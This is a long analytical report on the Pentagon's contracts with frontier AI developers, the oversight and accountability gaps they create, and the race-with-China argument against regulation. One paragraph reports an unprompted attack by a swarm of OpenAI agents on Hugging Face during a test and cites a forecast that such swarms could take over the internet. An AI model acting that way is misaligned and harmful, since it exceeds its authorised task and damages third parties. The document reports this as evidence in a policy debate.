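# AI Companies and National Security Agencies: Can Public Oversight Keep Pace?

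## How AI companies came to work for national security agencies

The US armed forces and intelligence agencies get their most capable AI from a few private companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are frontier developers, which means they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models to businesses, the public and the government. Their best-documented national security customer is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), since intelligence agencies publish very little about their purchases. The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War, although officially changing the name requires an act of Congress, as Vincent notes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

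These partnerships are recent. OpenAI banned military use of its models until January 2024. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies to run AI on its classified networks. Legislatures, auditors and courts normally oversee armed forces by tracking their budgets, contracts and records. They now also have to track privately owned software that companies keep changing. Whether they can keep such partnerships safe, transparent and accountable depends a good deal on what the agencies buy and on what terms.

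### What the agencies buy

The simplest purchase is a general chatbot for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon wants to use the military version of ChatGPT for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

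Uptake has been fast, at least by the Pentagon's own count. The War Department's press release of 1 May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, reports over 1.3 million users in five months and claims "hundreds of thousands of agents", which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with several steps. These figures don't measure how useful the tools are. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that twenty minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems, and that the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil at all.

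Classified work requires a separate version of an AI product. Classification is the government's system for restricting information whose release could harm national security, and DW lists its three main levels as confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon also has its own scale for cloud computing, called "Impact Levels". GenAI.mil runs at Impact Level 5, which is for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official term, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes it as the level for top secret and other highly sensitive material. Developers adapt their products to this market, as Anthropic did in June 2025 when it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified use, according to R&D World.

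Many military users have access to AI models only through another company's software. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is the best-known of these integrators. Its Maven Smart System combines military data for intelligence and operations staff, and can use a developer's model to help them analyze it. In a July 2025 notice, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office listed Maven among several platforms that already gave its staff access to commercial models (CDAO (2025)). Anthropic began working through an integrator in November 2024, when it partnered with Palantir and the cloud company Amazon Web Services to put Claude into secure government systems.

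Cloud companies own the secure computers on which the models run, so a single answer on an analyst's screen may depend on a developer, an integrator, a cloud provider and the military unit that set the task. An investigator trying to learn why an answer was wrong may have to question all four.

### How they buy it

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard terms on matters such as competition and pricing. Agencies usually buy office software this way. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each through its schedule, a catalogue of offers open to every agency (GSA (2025)).

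For newer technology, the Pentagon often uses an "other transaction" agreement, a binding contract outside the standard procurement regulations whose terms the two sides write themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists solicitation, publication, competition and pricing as subjects on which the usual requirements don't apply. Rules on procurement ethics and national security still apply, and the Pentagon is still legally required to hold a competition where it can.

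Congress created this power in 1989 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, and has widened it several times since. It is meant to attract companies that do not normally sell to the military and do not want to set up a special accounting system or give up intellectual property to do so. The legal test for a "nontraditional" contractor depends mainly on whether the company has recently done defence work under the full government cost-accounting standards. The company's size is irrelevant, so HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract data, lists OpenAI as both a large business and a nontraditional participant.

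Other transaction agreements give the Pentagon more flexibility but leave outsiders with less information. A company that loses an ordinary competition can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, and a protest makes facts about the award public. The GAO generally cannot hear protests over other transaction awards. If the Pentagon awarded a prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can also give the same company the follow-on production work without a new competition.

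The Pentagon's commitments under such agreements for prototypes and production grew about tenfold, from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for software acquisition programmes, and in April the President ordered the department to prefer them more generally. Yet the GAO found that the Pentagon did not know how many of its prototypes had led to production, because it did not track those that moved to standard contracts. The GAO also reviewed 18 weapon programmes that had begun with these agreements and found that ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said this was partly to get a better view of the contractor's costs. The sample contained no general AI models and the GAO does not generalise from it, but it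 suggests that the buyers themselves see less of a contractor's costs under the looser agreements.

### From refusal to partnership, 2018 to 2025

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with software, and Google supplied some of the AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Maven continued with other suppliers, including Palantir.

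OpenAI's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, had a broader ban, covering all "military and warfare" use, until the company removed the phrase in January 2024. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) treats these reversals as a departure from the companies' earlier commitments to safety. The order of events fits that reading, since OpenAI's first large Pentagon award came 17 months after its policy change and Google's came five months after its own. The dates don't show whether the companies changed their rules to win contracts or for other reasons, such as a changed view of the threat from China.

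OpenAI received the first award, a $200 million other transaction agreement to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", which the Pentagon announced in the War Department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). On the same day OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government, which gathered its existing public-sector work under one name. On 14 July the Pentagon announced the full group of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with limited supervision. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, as Albon observed in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

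A ceiling is the most that the government may spend under an agreement, and it can be far more than the government has committed. At signature the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1 per cent of the announced value. In HigherGov's copy of the record, last modified on 31 March 2026, the total was still about $2.0 million, although the end date had been extended by a year to June 2027. That record covers only one agreement, and payments for classified work may be recorded elsewhere. Even so, the combined ceiling of $800 million for the four companies is a poor guide to how much the government had paid them.

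The ceiling also matters for oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must make a written finding and inform Congress before it uses this authority for a prototype project above $500 million. A $200 million award is well below that threshold.

The two sides exchanged information as well as money. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and go to court if an agency refuses, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The documents show that the companies could receive briefings on military missions and would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. A developer in that position advises its own customer and has a commercial interest in what that customer buys next.

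### Onto the classified networks

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies whose models were already in use in the Pentagon's classified systems, DefenseScoop reported. It had supplied them through Palantir. Talks on a further agreement then broke down. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose.

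In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts, and the government normally reserves it for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Competitors quickly made their own deals. Press reports date xAI's agreement for classified systems to 23 February. On the afternoon of 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that a deal with the Pentagon was emerging, and he announced it a few hours later, according to Fortune (2026). He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

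On 1 May the Pentagon published its list of eight companies for Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* points out that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing environments in which models run, while Nvidia and the start-up Reflection represent open models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify. Nvidia's agreement concerns its Nemotron models, not its chips. Reflection had not yet released a model.

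A Pentagon official told reporters that some of the companies in the announcement had active contracts while others had only agreed to sign one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The department did not disclose what it would pay. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that Congress had received no details of the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She requested the full text and asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms.

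Google's place on the list shows how much its position had changed since 2018, when it withdrew from Maven after employees protested. In the week of the announcement, hundreds of employees urged the chief executive to keep Google's models out of classified work, partly because the secrecy would stop staff from learning about harmful uses, but the company went ahead.

### Who depends on whom

The Pentagon depends on these companies because it has no comparable models of its own. It follows what it calls a "commercial-first" policy of buying and adapting what American industry has already built. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, conceded in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and called this a mistake regardless of the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. TechSpot, however, describes Claude as "among the few" models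 available in classified settings.

Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September, roughly six months after the designation. The Pentagon can therefore replace a single developer, though doing so takes months. Because it replaced Anthropic with other frontier developers, its dependence on them as a group did not shrink.

Government ownership of AI infrastructure would be one way to reduce that dependence. The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for such infrastructure for fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk, which is more than fifty times the combined ceilings of the four agreements of July 2025.

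The figure is a request, not an appropriation. It was part of a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", and its Senate counterpart proposed to move nearly $69 billion of the administration's requests into the ordinary annual budget. If Congress granted the whole sum and the government built its own data centres, it would need the cloud companies less but would still need a developer's model unless it also learned to train one.

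The companies' need for the government is harder to measure, and direct revenue may be the smaller part of it. A contract ceiling of $200 million is less than 1 per cent of the $25 billion valuation that Reflection was reportedly seeking before it had released a model. OpenAI's price of $1 per agency makes sense as a way to win users, not as a source of income. Reputation may matter more. A news report carried by LexisNexis suggests that large corporate clients see sensitive government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. OpenAI treats national security as an area for expansion. Business Standard reported that in 2026 the company hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on the subject.

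Frontier developers also need things that only public authorities can give. They train and run large models in data centres, which need building permits and connections to the power grid. The US government controls exports of the most advanced chips used in these centres, so a developer that wants to build abroad may need its permission, as Nvidia does to sell to some foreign customers. The published award notices do not mention any of this, so they do not show how much official goodwill mattered to a company when it signed.

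But losing that goodwill can be expensive. In 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, though xAI received its Pentagon award soon afterwards. Anthropic fared worse after its dispute with the Pentagon over weapons and surveillance. The administration told federal agencies, including those that had no part in the dispute, to stop using the company's tools.

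## What accountability requires and how to measure whether it keeps pace

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. Politicians and companies often use the word to mean openness or simply good behaviour, but Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a narrower meaning that could be checked against the facts. He was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition also fits a company that does public work under contract.

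The actor owes its explanation to a particular forum, so a press release does not count. Scholars disagree more about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens holds that an actor who faces no possible penalty is only supplying information. He accepts informal penalties, such as a ruined reputation, and penalties imposed by someone other than the forum. An audit office usually cannot punish a ministry, but it can expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister. The GAO has the same relationship to the Pentagon, and its reports contribute to accountability if Congress is willing to act on them.

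### Transparency, oversight, control and safety

Accountability requires transparency, meaning that information about conduct is available, but Bovens points out that publishing information doesn't bring scrutiny by any particular forum. After The Intercept obtained and published the July 2025 agreements between the Pentagon and four frontier developers, anyone could read what the companies had promised. But Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer the outlet's questions about the agreements, and it had no power to make them answer.

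Oversight is the continuing examination of conduct by a body entitled to examine it. An inspector with a security clearance who reads the logs of a classified system every month is exercising oversight. But if she is not allowed to publish her findings, demand an explanation or report to anyone with power over the system, her work provides no transparency, control or accountability.

Control is the power to direct what someone does, through orders, money or rules. A defence secretary who secretly orders a unit to switch AI models overnight controls that unit, but nobody has to justify the switch to a forum, and the new model may be worse.

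Safety means avoiding harm, which is possible without accountability. A targeting model could run for years without contributing to a wrongful death while its operators answered to no outsider and nobody outside one unit knew it existed. There can also be accountability after safety has failed, since a fatal error can lead to an open inquiry, dismissals and compensation.

### Five tests for an overseer

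An overseer can hold an actor to account only if it can see the conduct, understand it, judge it independently, impose consequences and act in time. Seeing, understanding and imposing consequences follow directly from Bovens's definition. An overseer cannot question conduct it knows nothing about, or judge an explanation it does not understand.

The requirements of independence and timeliness follow from the purposes of accountability. Bovens's definition allows an actor's own superior to serve as the forum, as is normal in most public organisations. But Bovens also gives three reasons for wanting accountability: it lets voters and their representatives control those in office, curbs abuse of power, and helps organisations learn. A forum that depends on the actor is a weak check on abuse. A judgement that arrives after a programme has ended cannot correct that programme, although it may still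 offer lessons for the next one.

Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another. A congressional committee with full power over the Pentagon's budget will not use that power in response to a strike it has not been told about. Even partial information may be of little use. The Intercept reports that the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February 2026, so readers can tell that the parties agreed on something, but not who examines what.

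Several bodies can pass the tests together, as when an audit office finds waste and a parliament punishes it. This works only if they can share the information, which classification may prevent.

It is hard for an assessor of AI models to be both well informed and independent. Under the July 2025 agreements, the four companies were to supply the Pentagon with "risk forecasting", including predictions about the dangers of future frontier models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence. She would prefer independent assessment. But a developer knows things about its model that outsiders do not, so an independent assessor would still need access to the developer's staff and test results.

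Adding overseers does not always improve accountability. Bovens describes public bodies that answer to many forums, each with its own criteria, and warns that overly rigorous control can make agencies obsessed with rules.

### A hypothetical strike

Suppose that an integrator's software on a classified network combines drone images with intercepted messages. A frontier developer's model uses this data to rank forty buildings by how likely each is to contain an enemy unit. An officer has a few minutes to decide and approves a strike on the top-ranked building. The strike kills families sheltering there.

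The elements of this invented case are plausible. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, writes that targeting algorithms now cut decision times from days to minutes and sometimes seconds. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

| | Learning of the model's role | Explaining the ranking | Possible sanctions |
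|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only if the military or the integrator passes it on | Knows how it trained and tested the model, but not what data the model received that day | Loss of the contract, perhaps a civil claim |
| Integrator | Likely if its staff support the system | Knows how its software selected the data and worded the request | Loss of the contract, perhaps a civil claim |
| Commander | Through military reporting, if the report mentions the model | Knows what checks the officer had to make | Removal, military discipline, prosecution |
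| Minister | If the chain of command reports it | Knows the policy on using such tools | Hostile questioning by the legislature, loss of office |

One AI developer has already been unable to say whether its model played a part in a military strike. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had been used in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know.

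Journalists and relatives may learn of the deaths within hours, because the strike leaves bodies and a ruined building. They would find nothing at the site to show that a model had ranked it as a target. The public could therefore debate the strike at length without discussing the software.

To explain the ranking properly, an investigator would want to rerun it with the same model version, data, instructions and settings. The developer, the integrator and the military unit each hold some of these. If the developer has replaced the model since the strike and nobody has kept the old version, the investigator can only test its successor. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, because its later explanation may not reflect what led to the ranking.

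### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of "many hands". So many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with the problem, and each is hard to apply to the strike.

The forum can treat a whole organisation as the actor. This may work against a company, which can pay damages, but Bovens notes that most European countries exempt public bodies from criminal liability. The forum can instead hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below. That is simple and reaches the minister. However, the minister commands the officer but not the developer's engineers, whose duties to the government arise through a contract. A third option is to punish any member for the conduct of the whole group, which is quick but, in a large organisation, plainly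 unjust. Judging each person by what he or she did is the fairest method, but it requires the most information, which an investigator of this strike would lack.

The line between company and military is also becoming less clear. OpenAI's February amendment provides for company engineers to work inside the military and allows their deployment to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. If such an engineer had adjusted the model's instructions on the morning of the strike, there would be one more contributor to question, one employed by a private company.

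Thompson's problem assumes that somebody is to blame. The literature on the "responsibility gap", also called the accountability gap, considers the possibility that nobody is, at least in criminal law. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes the gap as the difficulty of attributing war crimes to people who have little or no control over an autonomous weapon system (AWS). The gap arises because a commander or programmer may help cause an unlawful attack and still escape liability unless a prosecutor can show intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains. In the hypothetical strike, the officer trusted the ranking and the engineers had never heard of the building. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) adds that victims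 struggle to use their right to a remedy when they cannot identify a perpetrator or learn how the decision was made.

Much of this literature concerns weapons that choose targets with little human involvement. Here an officer approved the target, so the gap should be narrower, but how much narrower depends on what the officer could check in the time available. An officer with only a ranked list and four minutes had less control than the word "approved" implies.

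The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller challenges the argument by comparing machines' mistakes with people's. He argues that autonomous weapons are free of human bias and negative emotion and could target more accurately. His comparison is persuasive here, since an officer who misreads a blurred photograph in good faith may not be a criminal either. But a misread photograph usually affects one decision, while a flaw in a widely used model can affect many units before anyone notices a pattern.

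Another reply is that no gap exists, because commanders already answer for every weapon and method they use, including software. Modern command responsibility dates to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. *AI Enabled Weapons* (Jenks and Roff, 2022) summarises the doctrine as criminal liability for foreseeable violations by subordinates, even without evidence that the commander shared their guilty state of mind, and argues that the doctrine will need to change for AI-enabled systems. A model is not a subordinate in the ordinary sense, and an officer's honest mistake may not be a violation for which the commander could be liable. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes adapting both command responsibility and accessory liability, the law on people who assist in a crime. Accessory liability could in principle apply to suppliers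 as well as soldiers.

The reply is more convincing under Bovens's definition of accountability, which does not require a conviction. Superiors can demand an explanation from a commander and remove him without proving a crime, so somebody can face consequences for the strike. The other tests are still hard to meet. Those superiors may have chosen the system, which would make them poor judges of it, and they cannot explain the ranking without the developer's help. Removing a commander also does not fix a fault in a model that other units are still using.

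### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the tendency of technology to change faster than the law the "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book-length collection on this problem. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some problems then fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight. His example is US air-quality law, in which Congress tied clean-up requirements to one ozone standard without allowing for changes to it, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically.

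Andrew Askland, who wrote the book's introduction, argues that technologies become difficult to change once they are tied to other systems. This is his reply to the case for lawyers leaving a technology alone until it is close to use, apart from matters such as dangerous materials and informed consent. The Pentagon's slow replacement of Anthropic's models on its classified networks partly supports his argument.

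To make "keeping pace" measurable, one can record the time from an act to its disclosure, to a judgement on it by a body with authority, and to a remedy, meaning a correction or compensation. One can then compare each delay with how quickly the technology changes. If the delay is D weeks and a new leading model typically appears every T weeks, D divided by T is roughly the number of model generations that pass before the overseer reaches that stage.

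The Pentagon announced the agreements on 14 July 2025, and The Intercept published their text about 60 weeks later, on 8 September 2026. This delay can be compared with the pace of change in AI models, using the Capabilities Index of the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. Seventeen models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The delay in disclosure was therefore between eight and nine times as long as the median lead. Epoch's scores show at least seven new leaders between the announcement and June 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

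This ratio is only a rough guide. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant differences. The leading model also may not be the one the Pentagon uses, and a classified network may keep an older version for months. The 60 weeks do show how much the relationship had changed before the public could read the text. By then, OpenAI had amended its agreement and the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic.

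The result also depends on which act and which audience one measures. The public learned of the agreements' existence on the day they were announced, so the delay for that fact was zero. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 became public after about 28 weeks, or four median leads, and then only with redactions. Congress can also be slow to learn the terms. Senator Warren requested the text of the eight classified-network agreements more than nine weeks after the Pentagon announced them. In the case of the strike, relatives might know of the deaths the same day, learn about the model a year later and never receive compensation.

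Some delay is unavoidable. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that accountability takes place mainly after the event, even where a forum monitors conduct as it happens. Bovens observes that officials who expect criticism adjust their policies beforehand, so a late judgement can still influence behaviour. It is less likely to influence people who expect to have changed jobs by the time it comes.

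One may also object that the speed of new models doesn't matter, because the duties stay the same. A commander has to distinguish civilians from combatants whichever model they use. The 2011 volume partly supports this view. In it, Lyria Bennett Moses warns that rules written for one technology tend to assume conditions that soon change. Ruth Carter and Marchant discuss the alternative of using broad principles, as financial regulation does, to set the desired outcome and let companies work out how to achieve it.

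The objection is a good argument against writing a new statute for every model. However, Carter and Marchant also find that regulators who rely on broad principles need more information and cooperation from companies to check compliance. Stable duties therefore make the legislature's work easier but investigations harder. A trial showing that one version of a model rarely confuses a shelter with a barracks is weak evidence about the next version, so someone has to repeat the trial before an officer relies on the new version.

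## The case for technological supremacy and the objections to it

Repeating a trial for every new version of a model takes time, and many officials in Washington believe that the United States has little to spare. They argue that the country must stay ahead of its rivals in AI and that heavy oversight would endanger its lead. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI gives the country that leads in it a large military advantage.
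2. A rival, chiefly China, is close behind.
3. Outside constraints, such as compulsory tests and reports, cost enough time to matter.
4. Close cooperation between the state and AI companies is the fastest way to turn models into military strength.
5. The government should therefore keep constraints light.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House task force on AI, gave a strong version of the case for technological supremacy in October 2026. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in remarks carried by Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He presented leading as a safety measure, arguing that coming second would increase the dangers from adversaries and that being first would help the government deal with them.

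Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the AI future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. *Winning the Race*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, compares competition in AI to the space race and tells agencies to remove rules that hold AI back. In 2017, China's government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

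These advocates accept some constraints. The Action Plan also calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and Clayton told CNBC that "We have to lead and lead responsibly", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. They disagree with their critics about how much constraint the country can tolerate and who should apply it.

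### What a lead is worth in war

The boldest claims concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He expects AI to speed up research, including on weapons and AI itself, so a country with a small lead would widen it.

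In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks people assert the danger of a Chinese lead more often than they demonstrate it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances would count for so little. China is strong in at least one of these areas, energy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor, in *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), that China's power capacity left it very well placed to run large amounts of computing.

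The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a historical reason for doubt. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, for example, but the United States overtook its rivals by training many ordinary engineers and spreading machine-based manufacturing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from adopting them, and expect adoption to be only as fast as organisational change.

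Neither work settles the military question. Ding's cases unfold over decades and concern economic power, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI. But the Pentagon's experience fits their view. The official who tried Claude at home found that American companies had already built better tools than the department gave its staff.

Cyberattacks best support the argument for supremacy, because software can do damage without new factories or retrained soldiers. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Amodei sells AI, and his forecast is weaker evidence than the attack itself. But the attack also complicates the argument, because the agents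 belonged to the leading side and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI research cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The true gap may be larger because Epoch dates models by their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article adds two months to account for this, based on a personal estimate.

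The gap would probably be wider if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies recover about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's report that a single campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, so the 6.5-month estimate is rough.

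These figures all compare models, not armed forces. If the Pentagon took eight months to put a new model on its classified networks and China's military took three, an American lead of seven months at the laboratories would shrink to two months in the field. The averages also hide differences between tasks. ChinaTalk finds China closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software largely by itself, a skill that matters for cyberattacks.

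A single number may also not be able to describe the frontier. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure it. The seven-month estimate is the best available guide to the gap between published models. It supports the claim that China is close, but it does not show that China is about to overtake the United States or that China's armed forces are seven months behind.

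### The missile gap

American politicians have misjudged a technological race before. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, many believed that the United States was falling behind in long-range missiles. In 1958 US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

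The missile gap favoured the United States. In September 1961, intelligence analysts cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, based on photographs from the new Corona spy satellites. Historians now generally put the number at four.

The error survived partly because of secrecy. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that gave him reason to doubt the gap, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights. The Air Force's interests also played a part, since it stood to receive more missiles and bombers and produced some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force.

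Outsiders can check claims about Chinese AI more easily in one respect, because Chinese companies have released many models that anyone can download and test. Outsiders still cannot test the models that either side keeps private. The companies that know most about the most advanced American AI also benefit from government contracts and light regulation, so their warnings about China deserve the same scrutiny as the Air Force's estimates did.

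But threat estimates can also be too low. In the late 1940s, American analysts thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably come in 1953, but it came in 1949. The missile gap is therefore a reason to require evidence and independent review of threat claims, not to assume they are false.

### What oversight costs in weeks

President Trump has argued that slowing down could give Chinese firms an advantage, and that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. He and his officials rarely say how many weeks of delay a particular test or report would cause.

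In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Twenty days is roughly a tenth of a seven-month lead, and even that overstates the loss, because a company can go on training its next model while it cannot sell the current one.

If every American model waits three weeks for tests while development continues, public releases run three weeks late, and the delay does not grow. If American progress instead slows by a fifth while China's pace stays the same, the United States loses about 2.4 months of its lead each year, and a seven-month lead would be gone in about three years.

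However, China's progress would probably slow too if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's article considers American companies holding each model back for an extra six months. If copying from American models, known as distillation, is worth about six months of progress to Chinese companies, the delay would set them back roughly as much as the American companies, and the American lead might hardly change. Cutting American computing power or limiting the use of AI to automate research would reduce the lead more, but in the writer's judgement probably wouldn't eliminate it. This reasoning depends on uncertain estimates of how much Chinese companies gain from distillation, and it assumes nobody steals the unreleased models.

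Many kinds of oversight do not slow the development of frontier models. An engineer can keep working while a colleague writes an incident report. A military trial of a targeting tool delays the unit that wants the tool, but not the developer's work on its next model. But if Ding is right about adoption, delays to military units matter most. An official who wants both speed and safety would then do better to pay for more testers and faster trials than to skip the trials, since a tool that fails in the field will also slow adoption.

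### Whether cooperation needs secrecy or exclusive ties

Part of the case for cooperation is sound, because the Pentagon cannot use frontier models quickly without help from the companies that make them. Those companies have to adapt the models to classified networks, fix faults and explain what changed in each update.

Relying on a single AI supplier exposes the Pentagon to interruptions, as its slow replacement of Anthropic showed. Agreements with several suppliers may take longer to arrange, but they protect against this risk.

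Some secrecy is also necessary. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, Asianet Newsable reported. Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people would go to supplant American leadership, although he did not say that a state was behind it. Espionage is a good reason to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), research plans and military targets, but a much weaker reason to withhold contract rules on who may use a model and who checks that use, since those rules would not help a foreign laboratory build anything.

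Close cooperation can also leave the government dependent on AI companies for information. IANS, summarising a report by India Narrative, says Washington's strategy will rest on the companies' assurances until the government can assess advanced systems independently. A government that skips outside checks to move faster will therefore find it harder to know how far ahead it is.

### A mathematical model of the race

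*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

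A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Rival teams cut safety because a small cut improves their chance of winning. When one team cuts, the other has a reason to follow, and they stop only when neither can gain from a further change. Economists call this point a Nash equilibrium, and where it lies depends on what the teams know.

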